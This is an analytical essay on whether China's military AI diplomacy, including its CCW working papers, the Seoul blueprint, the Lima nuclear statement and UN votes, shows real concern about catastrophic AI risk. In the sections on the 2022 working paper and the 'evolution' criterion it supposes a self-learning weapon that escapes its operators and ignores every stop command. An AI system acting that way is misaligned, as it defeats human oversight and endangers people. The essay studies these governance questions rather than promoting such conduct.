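# China's military AI positions as evidence about its concern over catastrophic AI risk

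## What the dispute is about

China's government holds that artificial intelligence (AI) must stay under human control in both military and civilian use, and Chinese diplomats have presented that principle to the United Nations for years. Writers on AI safety disagree about why. Some believe that China's leaders worry about catastrophic AI risk, the danger that misuse, an accident or a system escaping its operators causes mass death or a lasting loss of human control. Others believe that the leaders use the language of safety to gain ground on the United States. Both groups cite China's record on military AI, meaning the rules it proposes for autonomous weapons and the declarations it signs or declines to sign.

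Two events in the autumn of 2024 show how hard that record is to interpret. On 10 September, a summit on military AI in Seoul adopted a non-binding "Blueprint for Action" with a clause on human control of nuclear weapons. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit* reports that 61 countries signed and 30, including China, did not. On 16 November in Lima, President Xi Jinping and US President Joe Biden affirmed the "need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). China had declined one commitment and accepted a very similar one in under ten weeks. The Seoul clause was somewhat wider because it covered "all actions" concerning the use of nuclear weapons, as quoted in GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment*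 (2024), while the Lima statement covers only the decision to use them.

The dispute is over what China's Seoul decision and the Lima sentence reveal about whether its leaders fear an AI catastrophe. The blueprint China declined to sign in Seoul dealt with military AI as a whole, including stopping terrorists from using AI to spread weapons of mass destruction, as DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use* reported. Fortune's headline, *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024), presents the decision as a refusal of the nuclear rule, but a government that disliked any other part of the text, or who had drafted it, would have left the nuclear clause unsigned too. The Lima sentence is also ambiguous, because a government with no fear of AI could agree that people should decide on nuclear war.

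### The two camps

"China hawks" here means writers on AI safety who doubt Beijing's stated concern and put keeping a lead over China first. A clear example is *Promethean Rivalry* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS expects little from talks, considers China's weak safety culture a bigger danger than any gap in diplomatic agreements, and wants the United States to extend its advantage as far as it can. Two years earlier, CNAS (2023) warned that Beijing's hurry with new technology had invited disaster before. Hawks of this kind still accept some diplomacy, and *Promethean Rivalry* recommends more work on norms for AI in nuclear command and control.

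Cooperation advocates think that China's concern is real enough, or the shared interest strong enough, to justify negotiations. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that warns of human extinction from AI, lists the Lima statement among the signs that China wants to coordinate. In *Ahead of Beijing* (2026), Kelly, Beall and Elmgren describe a trip to China on which they argued that loss of control is a danger to both countries. Advocates need not trust Beijing much. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026), Sullivan calls the Lima statement significant and presses for more talks, but also writes that as Biden's national security adviser he worked hard to keep the American lead in AI.

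Some specialists on Chinese policy fit neither camp. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) described a marked change over two years in how China's AI community discusses safety. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) accepted that Chinese leaders had signalled concern, but judged that their immediate priority was innovation to drive growth, and that the government backed China's new AI safety institute mostly because it wanted to take part in global discussions.

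### What "concern" can mean

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "control". A Chinese official who calls for human control of AI may fear loss of control, meaning that a system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot stop it. In a July 2026 speech that MIRI quotes, Xi called for measures to "forestall loss of control". A government with this fear has reason to watch civilian laboratories as closely as weapons factories, since the dangerous system could come from either.

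The same official may instead be afraid of accidental war. AI could cause one without escaping human control or having aims of its own. It could misread a radar image, or act so fast in a crisis that commanders have no time to think. Sullivan says this risk is growing as both militaries adopt AI and shorten the time for decisions. He treats misaligned systems, which pursue aims their makers did not intend, as a separate and more distant danger. A general can take accidental war very seriously and still regard talk of runaway superintelligence as science fiction.

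The official may instead fear a rival's lead. A country that is behind in a technology gains from rules that slow the country in front. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, makes a hostile version of this argument, claiming that China favours AI arms control because it knows it is behind and because it intends to cheat. The same fear can also lead a government to refuse any rule that would bind its own forces while they catch up. This motive could therefore explain either signing or refusing an agreement, depending on the terms.

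Only some of these fears are about catastrophic AI risk. Fear of accidental war counts if AI could start the war and the war could kill on a catastrophic scale. A nuclear exchange triggered by a faulty AI warning system would qualify, even if no AI had escaped human control. Fear of a rival's lead does not count, because it is about who has AI, and a country may respond to it by building AI faster.

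Civilian documents are also hard to interpret. The China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns that the Communist Party's political goals remain central to how the Chinese state treats AI, and that parts of what the state regards as safe are unsafe by the standards of freer societies. For example, a rule that keeps a chatbot politically obedient can be called a safety rule. Military positions are easier to interpret in this respect, because a position on autonomous weapons or nuclear launch has little to do with censorship.

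The other meanings are still hard to tell apart. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, a study of how states signal their intentions, compares the problem to an algebraic expression with more than one unknown. An observer who does not know how much a state cares about each issue cannot tell which issue prompted its behaviour. His example is China's assertiveness in the South China Sea, which could stem from natural resources, regional military power, control of shipping or national identity. The United States would draw very different conclusions from each. The Lima statement has the same problem. Sullivan told reporters that day that it was a step forward on AI safety and risk (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). The Chinese side could have agreed to it to promote nuclear stability, or as a courtesy to an outgoing president.

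### How a diplomatic position can be evidence

Scholars of international relations distinguish cheap talk, which involves no sacrifice or risk for the speaker, from costly signals, which involve enough of either that a state would be unlikely to send them if it did not mean them. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two kinds of costly signal. A leader can tie his hands by making a public commitment that audiences at home will punish him for breaking, or sink costs by spending money or effort at once, for instance by mobilising troops.

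CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied this vocabulary to AI and counted policy statements and votes in multilateral bodies as ways of tying hands. That seems generous for promises of military restraint. A promise binds a government only if somebody can detect a breach and penalise the government for it. Sullivan points out that algorithms are far harder to count than missiles, and Yoder adds that domestic audiences seldom punish a leader for withdrawing a concession to an adversary.

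Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, used a model of crisis bargaining to argue that an adversary's statements can change beliefs about its intentions even when making them carries no direct penalty. In the model, states that feel threatened respond by arming or changing their alliances, so a government has reason to be careful about sounding hostile. This gives less reason to believe reassuring statements, since a government with hostile plans has good reason to sound friendly.

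For Yoder, a signal is credible when it would be expensive for a dishonest sender, whatever it costs an honest one. Honest senders are then likelier to send it. The likelihood ratio puts a number on this idea:

likelihood ratio = (probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true) ÷ (probability of the observation if it is false)

The odds after an observation equal the odds before it multiplied by the ratio. A ratio near 1 barely changes the belief.

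Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a neighbour is afraid of burglars. The neighbour might say that you can't be too careful these days, which nearly everybody says. He might also buy an expensive alarm, which few people do and hardly anyone does without a reason. The calculation below uses invented but plausible numbers.

| Observation | Probability if he is afraid | Probability if he is not | Likelihood ratio | Belief that he is afraid, starting from 50% |
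|---|---|---|---|---|
| He makes the remark | 90% | 80% | 1.1 | 53% |
| He buys the alarm | 30% | 3% | 10 | 91% |
| He buys no alarm | 70% | 97% | 0.7 | 42% |

Buying the alarm is strong evidence of fear, but the remark is almost worthless as evidence. Not having an alarm is only weak evidence against fear, because most frightened people don't buy one either. Other motives for buying an alarm make the purchase weaker evidence. If insurers start offering a discount for alarms and 15% of unafraid people now buy one, frightened people go from being 10 times as likely as unafraid people to buy an alarm to only twice as likely.

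A general statement that AI must remain under human control is weak evidence of concern, because most governments would make it whether or not they were afraid. Giving up a useful weapon would be stronger evidence, which is why military positions attract so much attention. Rules for civilian AI burden a government relatively little, because companies bear much of the expense and the state gains power over them. Military restraint puts the state's own security at risk. Yoder examines its main forms, including cutting forces, accepting arms control and forgoing offensive technology even when it is the most efficient kind, and finds that each tends to leave a state more vulnerable to its rivals, even if that state has no hostile aims.

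If restraint requires sacrifice even from a state that sincerely wants it, sincere states will often decline it, so a refusal proves little. This is especially true of AI. A government could dread an AI catastrophe and still build military AI, reasoning that its own restraint would not affect American systems. Chinese refusals are therefore weaker evidence of indifference than they first appear, as is the absence of alarm. Accepting a commitment is strong evidence of concern only if the commitment would constrain the Chinese military.

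China's friendly statements are even harder to interpret because it is a rising power. A rising state with hostile aims gains from cooperating while it is weak, because cooperation keeps stronger states from acting against it. Yoder cites the early 2000s, when observers in Washington could learn little from China's cooperation with American-led institutions about what it would do once it was stronger.

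The ratio also rules out a common way of arguing. If signing a text is evidence of fear, then declining to sign it must be at least slight evidence against fear. A hawk who takes Seoul as proof of indifference and Lima as a trick holds a view that no Chinese act could change. So does a cooperation advocate who takes Lima as proof of fear and blames Seoul on the drafting. Lima may have been a trick, or the drafting may explain Seoul, but each claim needs its own evidence.

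### Where states negotiate, and over what kind of control

The main forum for discussing autonomous weapons is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that bans or limits particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. Its members have discussed the subject since 2013, and since 2017 have done so in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which meets in Geneva and, despite its name, consists of national delegations. The talks cover lethal autonomous weapons systems, which select and attack targets without further human intervention, although states dispute the exact definition.

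The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) notes that the CCW decides by consensus, which gives any state an effective veto. Boulanin's *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems* gives two examples of the effect. In 2021 Russia, India and Cuba opposed most of a draft report, so the chair could publish it only as his own summary. In 2022 the group adopted a report, but delegations had cut most of its substance and could agree on only one recommendation, that discussion of the proposals should "intensify" the following year.

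The consensus rule in Geneva makes it easier for a delegation to voice support for a treaty it might not sign, because it can be confident that another delegation will block the treaty. Nobody then learns whether the supportive delegation would have signed.

In the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which handles disarmament and international security, every UN member has a seat, a majority is enough to pass a resolution, and each state's vote is recorded. Its resolutions are not binding, so a vote there has little military consequence, but a state cannot rely on another's veto to avoid taking a position. The Lieber Institute reports that in November 2025, 156 states backed a First Committee resolution calling for urgent action towards a binding instrument, while the United States and Russia voted against it and China abstained. Outside the UN, groups of governments write non-binding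 texts and invite others to join. These include the Seoul blueprint and the American-drafted Political Declaration on military AI. China has not joined the Political Declaration.

In all of these places, delegates argue about "human control", a phrase that covers two arrangements. With a human "in the loop", the machine may find and propose a target, but a person must approve each attack. With a human "on the loop", the machine attacks by itself while a person supervises and can stop it. If the person does nothing, perhaps because he is tired, overloaded or out of radio contact, the first kind of weapon does not fire, while the second does.

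Chinese statements draw on both ideas. In a 2023 speech to the UN Security Council that MIRI quotes, China's ambassador Zhang Jun wanted to ensure that "autonomous machine killing does not occur", which points to a person approving each attack. He also asked that humanity keep the ability to "press the stop button at critical moments", a request that a supervisor on the loop would satisfy. The Lieber Institute finds that China's position in the GGE is closer to supervision than to approval of every targeting decision. The Lima sentence sets a stricter standard for a much narrower matter, placing the decision to use nuclear weapons itself under human control.

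## Which autonomous weapons China says it would ban

Between 2016 and 2022, China submitted four papers on autonomous weapons and military AI to the CCW, and its delegation made an important statement from the floor in 2018. China supported a binding treaty for most of that time, but the range of weapons it wanted the treaty to cover became very narrow.

### The 2016 and 2018 papers

In *The position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation to CCW 5th Review* (December 2016), China supported "a legally binding protocol on issues related to the use of LAWS" (lethal autonomous weapons systems). It doubted that such weapons could tell soldiers from civilians, and said that they could not judge proportionality, the legal requirement that harm to civilians not be excessive compared with the military gain. It expected difficulty in holding anyone accountable for what the weapons did, and warned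 that they would make wars cheaper and therefore more frequent. Governments already review new weapons for legality, but China argued that these reviews differ from state to state and are not binding.

Those objections apply to almost any weapon that picks its own targets, so a treaty based on them could have been far-reaching. But China left the scope open because it wanted states to agree on a definition first. It asked for a strict account of the human role and rejected "meaningful human control", a phrase used by campaigners for a ban, as too vague. Wareham (2018), in *Statement to the Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts*, urged governments on behalf of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots to spell out the principles of meaningful human control and to prohibit any weapon without an acceptable level of human control. The Lieber Institute describes China as committed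 to "meaningful human control", but China's 2021 and 2022 papers refer only to "human control".

In 2016 and again in 2022, China's model for a ban was the CCW's 1995 Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons. The protocol prohibits states from using or transferring lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. States may still develop and make these weapons, and their armies may use lasers for other purposes, such as attacking optical equipment, even if the beam accidentally blinds someone. A similar treaty would ban a narrow class of weapon early without restricting the wider technology.

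China described the weapons it meant in a second paper, released a few days before the end of the April 2018 session in Geneva. Kania (2018), in *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, found that this paper defined lethal autonomous weapons systems by five features and left out China's earlier support for a treaty. On 13 April, however, the delegation announced its "desire to negotiate and conclude" a protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. Kania quotes the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which reported that the delegation stressed the ban would cover only use.

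Kania, a researcher at CNAS, interprets this sequence as strategic ambiguity, which lets China side with the supporters of a ban and keep its options open. China may also have limited its proposed ban to use because it was following the blinding-laser protocol, which doesn't ban development either. But leaving out development matters more for autonomous weapons than for lasers, because a weapon that learns could escape its operators' control during a trial, while a laser on a test range endangers only the people near it.

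### The 2021 position paper

According to the state news agency Xinhua (2021), Ambassador Li Song presented what he called China's first proposal to regulate military uses of AI on 13 December 2021. The text, the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021), covers military AI in general and does not propose a ban. China wrote that weapon systems "must be under human control" and that states must make efforts "to ensure human suspension at any time". It wanted people to bear final responsibility and asked states to avoid prematurely using technologies that might have serious consequences.

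All the main meanings of "concern" appear in this document. China demanded that people be able to suspend a weapon at any time, which addresses loss of control. It also asked the major powers to prevent "strategic miscalculation" and the escalation of conflicts, which addresses accidental war. Other passages are consistent with worry about a rival's lead. China called on states to "refrain from seeking absolute military advantage", and it opposed "overstretching the notion of national security" and man-made barriers in science and technology. These two objections fit American restrictions on technology exports, although China did not name the United States.

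The text therefore doesn't show which fear mattered most to its drafters. The proposal also didn't require China to do anything specific. The journal article *The PRC considers military AI ethics* cites a description of such documents as "more aspirational than actionable" and concludes that they reveal little about the views of the PLA, China's armed forces, on the ethics of military AI.

### The 2022 working paper

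China returned to the idea of a ban in July 2022 with its *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, which the UN issued as CCW/GGE.1/2022/WP.6. This paper is more favourable to autonomy than the 2016 paper. China wrote that LAWS can be "a tool to maintain national security" as well as a humanitarian problem, and that autonomy helps weapons survive and adapt on the battlefield. It no longer claimed that LAWS were incapable of proportionate decisions, and it warned that a general prohibition could undermine states' legitimate defence. It proposed that governments classify autonomous weapons as unacceptable or acceptable, prohibit the unacceptable ones and regulate the rest.

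Paragraph 11 lists the characteristics of an unacceptable weapon:

1. Lethality: it has a sufficient lethal payload and the means to deliver it.
2. Autonomy: "absence of human intervention and control during the entire process of executing a task".
3. Impossibility of termination: once it has started, there is no way to end the operation.
4. Indiscriminate killing: it will carry out its mission of killing and maiming "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets".
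5. Evolution: by interacting with its environment it can learn autonomously and expand its functions and capabilities "in a degree exceeding human expectations".

The wording is nearly identical to that of 2018, but China had changed the list's purpose. In 2018 the five features defined LAWS, so a weapon that lacked any one of them was not a LAWS. By 2022 they defined only the unacceptable weapons, and China accepted that other autonomous weapons also needed regulation, which makes the later proposal wider on paper.

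China did not make clear how many of the five characteristics a weapon must have to be banned. It introduced the list with the words "should include but not limited to", so other characteristics could be added. In paragraph 12, it wrote that states could follow the example of the blinding-laser protocol and work towards a legal instrument prohibiting systems "with all of the five characteristics". Read literally, this makes having all five sufficient for a ban but leaves open what should happen to a weapon with three or four.

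The Chinese delegation resolved most of this ambiguity during the discussions. *Potential convergence confronts persistent obstinance at the GGE on autonomous weapons* (Acheson, 2022) reports that Canada questioned the emphasis on lethality because it might allow states to make and use non-lethal autonomous weapons. China replied that the five characteristics must be taken together and none could be singled out, so it saw no problem with including lethality. Under this answer, a weapon must have all five characteristics to fall under the ban. Adding a sixth would therefore narrow the ban, even though "not limited to" appears to leave room to widen it.

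In paragraph 13, China described the weapons it considers acceptable. They may be highly autonomous, but they are "always under human control", can be suspended by people at any time, and comply with the laws of war, including the rules on proportionality and on distinguishing civilians from combatants. A human "on the loop", who supervises the weapon and can stop it, would be enough to meet the requirement for human control.

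China would leave regulation of these weapons to each country. In paragraph 14 it asked states to take measures to reduce risk, but wanted them to choose the "specific measures and implementation mechanism based on their own national situation". It also asked for self-restraint in research, training for the people who build and use the weapons, and international ethical norms. It proposed no inspections and no common standard for how quickly or reliably a stop command must work.

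### Three weapons put to the test

Three hypothetical weapons show what these paragraphs would cover. The first is a loitering munition, a small drone that circles over an area and dives onto a target. It finds and attacks armoured vehicles by itself, while an operator watches over a radio link and can call off the attack. The second is a swarm of explosive drones that an army launches against enemy air defences. The drones attack only radars, and nobody can recall them after launch, perhaps because their designers left out a radio that the enemy could jam. The third weapon keeps learning in the field, acquires abilities its makers did not foresee and ignores every command to stop.

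| | Loitering munition with an abort link | Radar-hunting swarm with no recall | Self-learning weapon that nobody can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Autonomy | No, the operator can intervene | Yes, if ordering the launch does not count as intervention | Yes |
| Impossibility of termination | No | Yes | Yes |
| Indiscriminate killing | No | No | Only if it attacks regardless of target |
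| Evolution | No | No | Yes |
| Banned under paragraph 12? | No | No | Only if it is also indiscriminate |
| Acceptable under paragraph 13? | Yes, if it complies with the laws of war | No, because nobody can suspend it | No |

The loitering munition has one of the five characteristics and fits China's description of acceptable weapons well. If the enemy jams its abort link, people can no longer suspend it "at any time". It then stops being acceptable, though it still would not fall under the ban, unless its designers have made it break off when it loses contact.

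The swarm fits neither of the two categories China asked for. It cannot be acceptable, because nobody can suspend it, and the ban does not cover it, because it discriminates between targets and does not learn. Whether it counts as lethal might also be disputed, since China asked the experts to distinguish weapons aimed at equipment from weapons aimed at people. China's paper contains no rule for such a swarm, though one would make a practical difference because an army could have good reasons to want the weapon.

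Whether a weapon meets the autonomy criterion also depends on when its task begins. If "the entire process" includes a commander's choice of area and order to launch, then a human has intervened and the swarm doesn't meet that criterion either. On that reading, only a weapon that launched itself would meet it. China invited more specific criteria for autonomy and evolution, so it seems to have recognised that both were unfinished.

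The self-learning weapon matters most for catastrophic AI risk. The ban would not cover it as long as it attacked only enemy soldiers, even though its operators have completely lost control of it. Most weapons with unforeseen abilities probably cannot be relied on to keep choosing their targets properly, and a defender of China's wording could argue that the ban therefore covers them. But the criterion describes a machine that kills regardless of its target, and a machine that might later do so does not clearly meet it.

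### Whether the ban would restrain anyone

Kania argued in 2018 that a ban on weapons with these features could be symbolic while implicitly legitimising everything outside it. The ban would not cover a weapon with a shutdown device, or a highly autonomous weapon with even limited human involvement and the ability to recognise legitimate targets. She contrasts China's criteria with the definition in a 2011 PLA dictionary, which describes an AI weapon as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically. A weapon that fits this definition could not fall under China's proposed ban, because a weapon that distinguishes enemy targets is not indiscriminate.

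Gerald Mako, who wrote the Lieber Institute's analysis, calls the definition "remarkably narrow". He thinks that requiring all five traits leaves many systems China is developing outside the ban, so Beijing risks little by proposing it. He adds that using these systems could still violate the laws of war, for instance if they failed to recognise civilians in a cluttered setting, and that responsibility is harder to assign when a person is only partly involved. China kept the definition unchanged through the Geneva sessions of 2025.

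Existing law strengthens the critics' case. Indiscriminate attacks are already illegal, and the Lieber Institute notes that China is a party to Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that contains the main rules against them. Any weapon with all five characteristics kills indiscriminately by definition, and no army could lawfully use a weapon that does so, whether or not it could learn or be stopped. A new treaty would add a named category and perhaps some stigma, but it would hardly change what the PLA is free to do.

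Other governments' proposals had a similar weakness. In 2022 seven European states, including France and Germany, suggested outlawing weapons that operate "completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command". Acheson reports that Canada objected to part of their text because it presented an existing requirement of the laws of war as a new commitment. Canada also said that human control need not always be in real time. The European proposal might well have allowed the radar-hunting swarm too, since a commander in a chain of command would have launched it. The proposals differ on the self-learning weapon. If it had escaped human control and the chain of command, the European states would have outlawed it however accurately it aimed, while China would not.

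Not all the critics who call China's definition narrow judged it independently. *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, which compares 12 definitions from states and international organisations, cites Roberts and colleagues for the judgement that China's is "extremely narrow", and they in turn cite Kania. The paper also criticises the British definition for concentrating on systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", another very demanding requirement. China was unusual in requiring five separate features, but other military powers had also defined autonomous weapons as machines that did not yet exist.

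### The case for a real first limit

China did ask for a legal instrument, which its main rivals refused. Kania lists the United States, Russia, Israel, France and the United Kingdom as having rejected a ban by April 2018. Four years later, Acheson found that Russia denied any new rule was necessary and Britain maintained that existing law was suitable. *Proposals Related to Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Anand and Puscas, 2023) summarises a joint paper in which the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada, Japan and South Korea proposed non-binding principles and good practices. A treaty with a very narrow scope can still be expanded, because it establishes that some autonomous weapons are unlawful as a class and gives later negotiators a text to amend.

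This argument would be stronger if China had proposed a way to widen the ban. Its invitation to develop better criteria for autonomy and evolution might offer one, since looser criteria would cover more weapons. But China insists that the ban apply only to weapons with all five features, so a weapon that could be stopped or that chose its targets would remain outside it, however loosely states defined evolution.

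*Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction*, by the political scientists Qiao-Franco and Bode (2023), concludes that China repeatedly supports a legal ban while promoting a narrow understanding of what it would apply to. The Chinese delegates to the Geneva talks whom they interviewed do not regard the definition as narrow, according to passages reproduced in an online forum post, *China's position on autonomous weapons*. The delegates expect rapid progress to make weapons with no human oversight a reality soon, especially in technologically advanced countries such as the United States.

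The delegates may well believe this, and it would explain why China wants to ban weapons that critics call imaginary. But it answers only part of the criticism. Armies may build many weapons with no human oversight, which would meet the autonomy criterion, but the ban would cover only those that are also impossible to stop, indiscriminate and able to develop beyond their designers' expectations. No army has a reason to want a weapon that kills its own troops as readily as the enemy's. The answer also points to an American threat, so a government could give it sincerely because it fears falling behind the United States, not because it fears losing control of its own machines.

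### Loss of control in the evolution criterion

Readers interested in catastrophic AI risk have noticed the evolution criterion in particular. One commenter on the forum post complained that the law would not apply to anything anybody would have tried to make, "short of prepotent superintelligence", meaning an AI too powerful for humanity to resist. Another concluded that the Chinese government strongly favours autonomous weapons but strongly opposes the kind of killer robot seen in films. The first comment was a criticism, but it implies that China's description of a machine that learns by itself, outgrows human expectations and cannot be switched off reasonably describes loss of control, the danger that worries many AI safety writers most.

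The other four conditions already exempt nearly every weapon a military might order, so China did not need this criterion to keep the ban from constraining militaries. Its inclusion suggests that the drafters were thinking of machines escaping human control. Other passages support that interpretation. Kania quotes the 2018 paper on how human–machine interaction helps to prevent indiscriminate killing "caused by breakaway from human control". In 2022 China wrote that weapons with all five characteristics "clearly have anti-human characteristics". But China was not alone in raising the idea. Acheson records Nigeria warning in 2022 that autonomous weapons might be capable of self-evolution, which would hinder human control of them. A Chinese diplomat could have taken the idea from the general discussion even if no one in Beijing was seriously worried about it.

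The criterion is also hard to apply as a safeguard, because people usually discover that a system has exceeded their expectations only after the army has used it. A workable rule would have to restrict a system's capacity to learn in the field and require testing before deployment. One forum commenter asked how the wording would apply to AI agents that keep an external memory or learn a task from a few examples. Such an agent can gain abilities during use without any change to its underlying model, and it is unclear from China's paper whether that counts as evolution.

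The PLA has its own reasons to dislike uncontrollable weapons. Kania judged it unlikely to release fully autonomous killer robots, because its command culture favours centralised control and its officers hesitate to give even human subordinates much independence. The PLA is the armed wing of the Communist Party, so a weapon that commanders cannot control is a political problem as well as a military one. *China and the Ethics of Military AI* (Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson, 2026) finds the same priority in Chinese official, military and academic writing, where "Party-led human control" is one of three defining principles. Another is deliberate ambiguity, used to balance international cooperation against national security.

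This makes the Chinese preference for control more believable, but it makes the proposed ban weaker evidence of concern about catastrophic AI risk. An army loses nothing by banning a weapon it would never want, whether its leaders fear an AI catastrophe or only insubordination. Because of the evolution criterion, a government that worries about runaway AI would be somewhat more likely to make this proposal, but a government without that worry could have made it almost as easily.

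The text may also reflect more than one intention. Qiao-Franco and Bode trace China's ambivalence about autonomous weapons to competing practices in its economy, science, defence and diplomacy. If they are right, the evolution criterion could reflect real anxiety among some of the people involved, while the requirement that a weapon have all five features protects the interests of others.

The more demanding promise is in paragraph 13, where China wrote that people must be able to suspend an acceptable weapon at any time, but China left the measures to each state's discretion. A binding version would rule out the radar-hunting swarm and force designers to plan for jammed radio links. Because it would constrain the PLA, accepting it would be much better evidence that the government is concerned about losing control.

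## How China has voted and negotiated at the UN since 2023

States have not begun to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons, so China has never had to accept or reject one. But the UN General Assembly has voted on the subject every year since 2023, and in 2026 China took part in the Geneva talks that were to decide whether negotiations should start. China's votes and its conduct in those talks are partial evidence of whether it wants the ban it proposed in the CCW, since a government that wants a treaty would normally help start negotiations.

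### Four years of votes

Each resolution goes to the First Committee and then, usually in December, to the full Assembly. The table shows the three countries' committee votes for 2023 and 2026 and their full Assembly votes for 2024 and 2025.

| Year | Total (for–against–abstaining) | China | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Committee 164–5–8; Assembly 152–4–11 | Abstained | For | Against |
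| 2024 | Assembly 166–3–15 | Abstained | For | Against |
| 2025 | Committee 156–5–8; Assembly 164–6–7 | Abstained | Against | Against |
| 2026 | Committee 163 for, 5 against | Not against | Against | Against |

The 2023 resolution required very little. In it, states called for urgent attention to autonomous weapons and asked the Secretary-General to report on governments' views, according to *Große Mehrheit gegen Kampfroboter* in the German newspaper nd. The United States voted for the text in committee even though it opposed new binding law, so a government could support the resolution and still reject a treaty. China abstained, although it said it favoured a treaty. The voting record for the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023) gives the full Assembly's total.

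One possible reason is disagreement over the forum. According to the UN record of the meeting, Russia's delegate told the committee that the text was "aimed at undermining" the work of the GGE, the CCW's expert group in Geneva. China also regards the CCW as the right place for the subject, and it may have shared Russia's objection without wanting to vote against the majority.

The forum could also explain China's next abstention, in 2024. That year's resolution set up informal consultations in the General Assembly, outside the expert group, and 96 states attended them in May 2025. The roll call for the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) shows that only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against it. China was one of 15 states that abstained, a group that included India, Iran, Israel, Ukraine, Poland and the three Baltic states. These governments are very unlikely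 to have shared one motive, so the abstention alone does not show why China abstained.

The choice of forum explains much less of China's abstention in 2025. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) describes a modest text that supported the expert group rather than mandating further consultations. In the resolution, states called on the CCW's parties to finish a set of "elements for an instrument", with a view to future negotiations. They also noted the Secretary-General's calls for a "two-tier approach" that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others, which is how China had divided them in its 2022 paper. The resolution therefore came close to China's stated position on where to negotiate, in what order and with what structure. China still abstained, both in the committee on 6 November and in the full Assembly on 1 December.

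China explained its vote in committee, but Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) lists the speakers without their reasons. China may have disliked any mention of negotiations before states had agreed on what they were negotiating about. It did not object to resolutions on military AI in general. On the day of the Assembly's vote, 167 states adopted a wider text on AI in the military domain. China probably voted for it, since it is not among the five opponents or five abstainers listed in the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

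The UN library's record for General Assembly resolution 80/57, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), lists China among 12 "additional sponsors", but the list almost certainly belongs to another resolution. It also names Russia, which voted against 80/57, and Nicaragua, which abstained. Five of the other states listed, including Mexico and the Philippines, had already co-sponsored the text in committee, so they could not have been additional sponsors. The record cites the Assembly's 51st meeting as the source for the list, but the Assembly voted on the resolution at its 52nd.

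In October 2026 the First Committee went further and called for negotiations. An AFP report in Hürriyet Daily News (2026) gives 163 votes in favour and names five states against: the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea. China therefore did not vote against the resolution, but it is not clear from the report whether it voted in favour, abstained again or was absent. This matters because a vote in favour would have been China's first for a resolution in this series on autonomous weapons, and this resolution was the most demanding of them.

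### "When the conditions are mature"

A week before the 2025 committee vote, China called the CCW the most appropriate forum and said that it "supports the negotiation of an international legally binding instrument when the conditions are mature". It said states should first "seek consensus on the relevant working characterisations and the scope of the regulation". Both quotations are from the English version of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons* (2025).

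China thus names two things that must come first: a working characterisation, which is a provisional description of which weapons count as lethal autonomous weapons systems, and the scope of regulation, which is what the treaty would do about them, such as which it would ban and which it would only restrict. China had already asked in 2016 for a definition to come first. The reference to mature conditions makes the overall position weaker than the April 2018 announcement, which had no such condition.

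The Chinese text of China's bilingual *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons* is more demanding than the English. The English has "seek consensus", but under the Chinese wording all parties should first reach agreement (*dacheng yizhi*). Delegations can start negotiating while they are still seeking consensus, but not if they must reach agreement first. The Chinese also ends its list of topics with *deng*, roughly "and so on", which leaves room for further preconditions. The English may simply be a loose translation, since the document has other slips, such as "excise restraint" for "exercise restraint".

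In a forum that works by consensus, this condition lets any party control the timetable. Conditions are not mature as long as any state disputes the definition, and China is one of the states disputing it. If China insists on its five-characteristics test, which hardly any other government accepts as a limit on a ban, that alone would prevent agreement.

The condition is still defensible, because states that haven't agreed on what they are discussing can spend years negotiating a text that each understands differently. In the same statement, China described the risks of military AI as "huge" and asked countries to show restraint in developing AI weapons. The ban it announced in 2018 had covered only their use. But restraint is voluntary, and China did not say what it would give up itself.

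China repeated this position in 2026 at the Shangri-La Dialogue, an annual security conference in Singapore, where the head of its delegation, Meng Xiangqing, said that it supports a binding instrument when conditions are mature. *China opposes devt and use of lethal intelligent weapons*, a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, says he also warned that letting algorithms control life and death could lead to "technological loss of control" and make scenes from *The Terminator* real. This warning is much closer to catastrophic AI risk than the usual diplomatic language about the laws of war, but it was a remark at a conference and did not commit the PLA to anything.

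China's written statements have sometimes left out the treaty. Its *Working paper* (2025), prepared for a CCW meeting that November, supported continued "discussions" in the expert group and "adhering to consensus-building", but did not call for a binding instrument. For the Review Conference a year later, China wanted states to examine how well they had carried out the convention and then "decide on the way forward".

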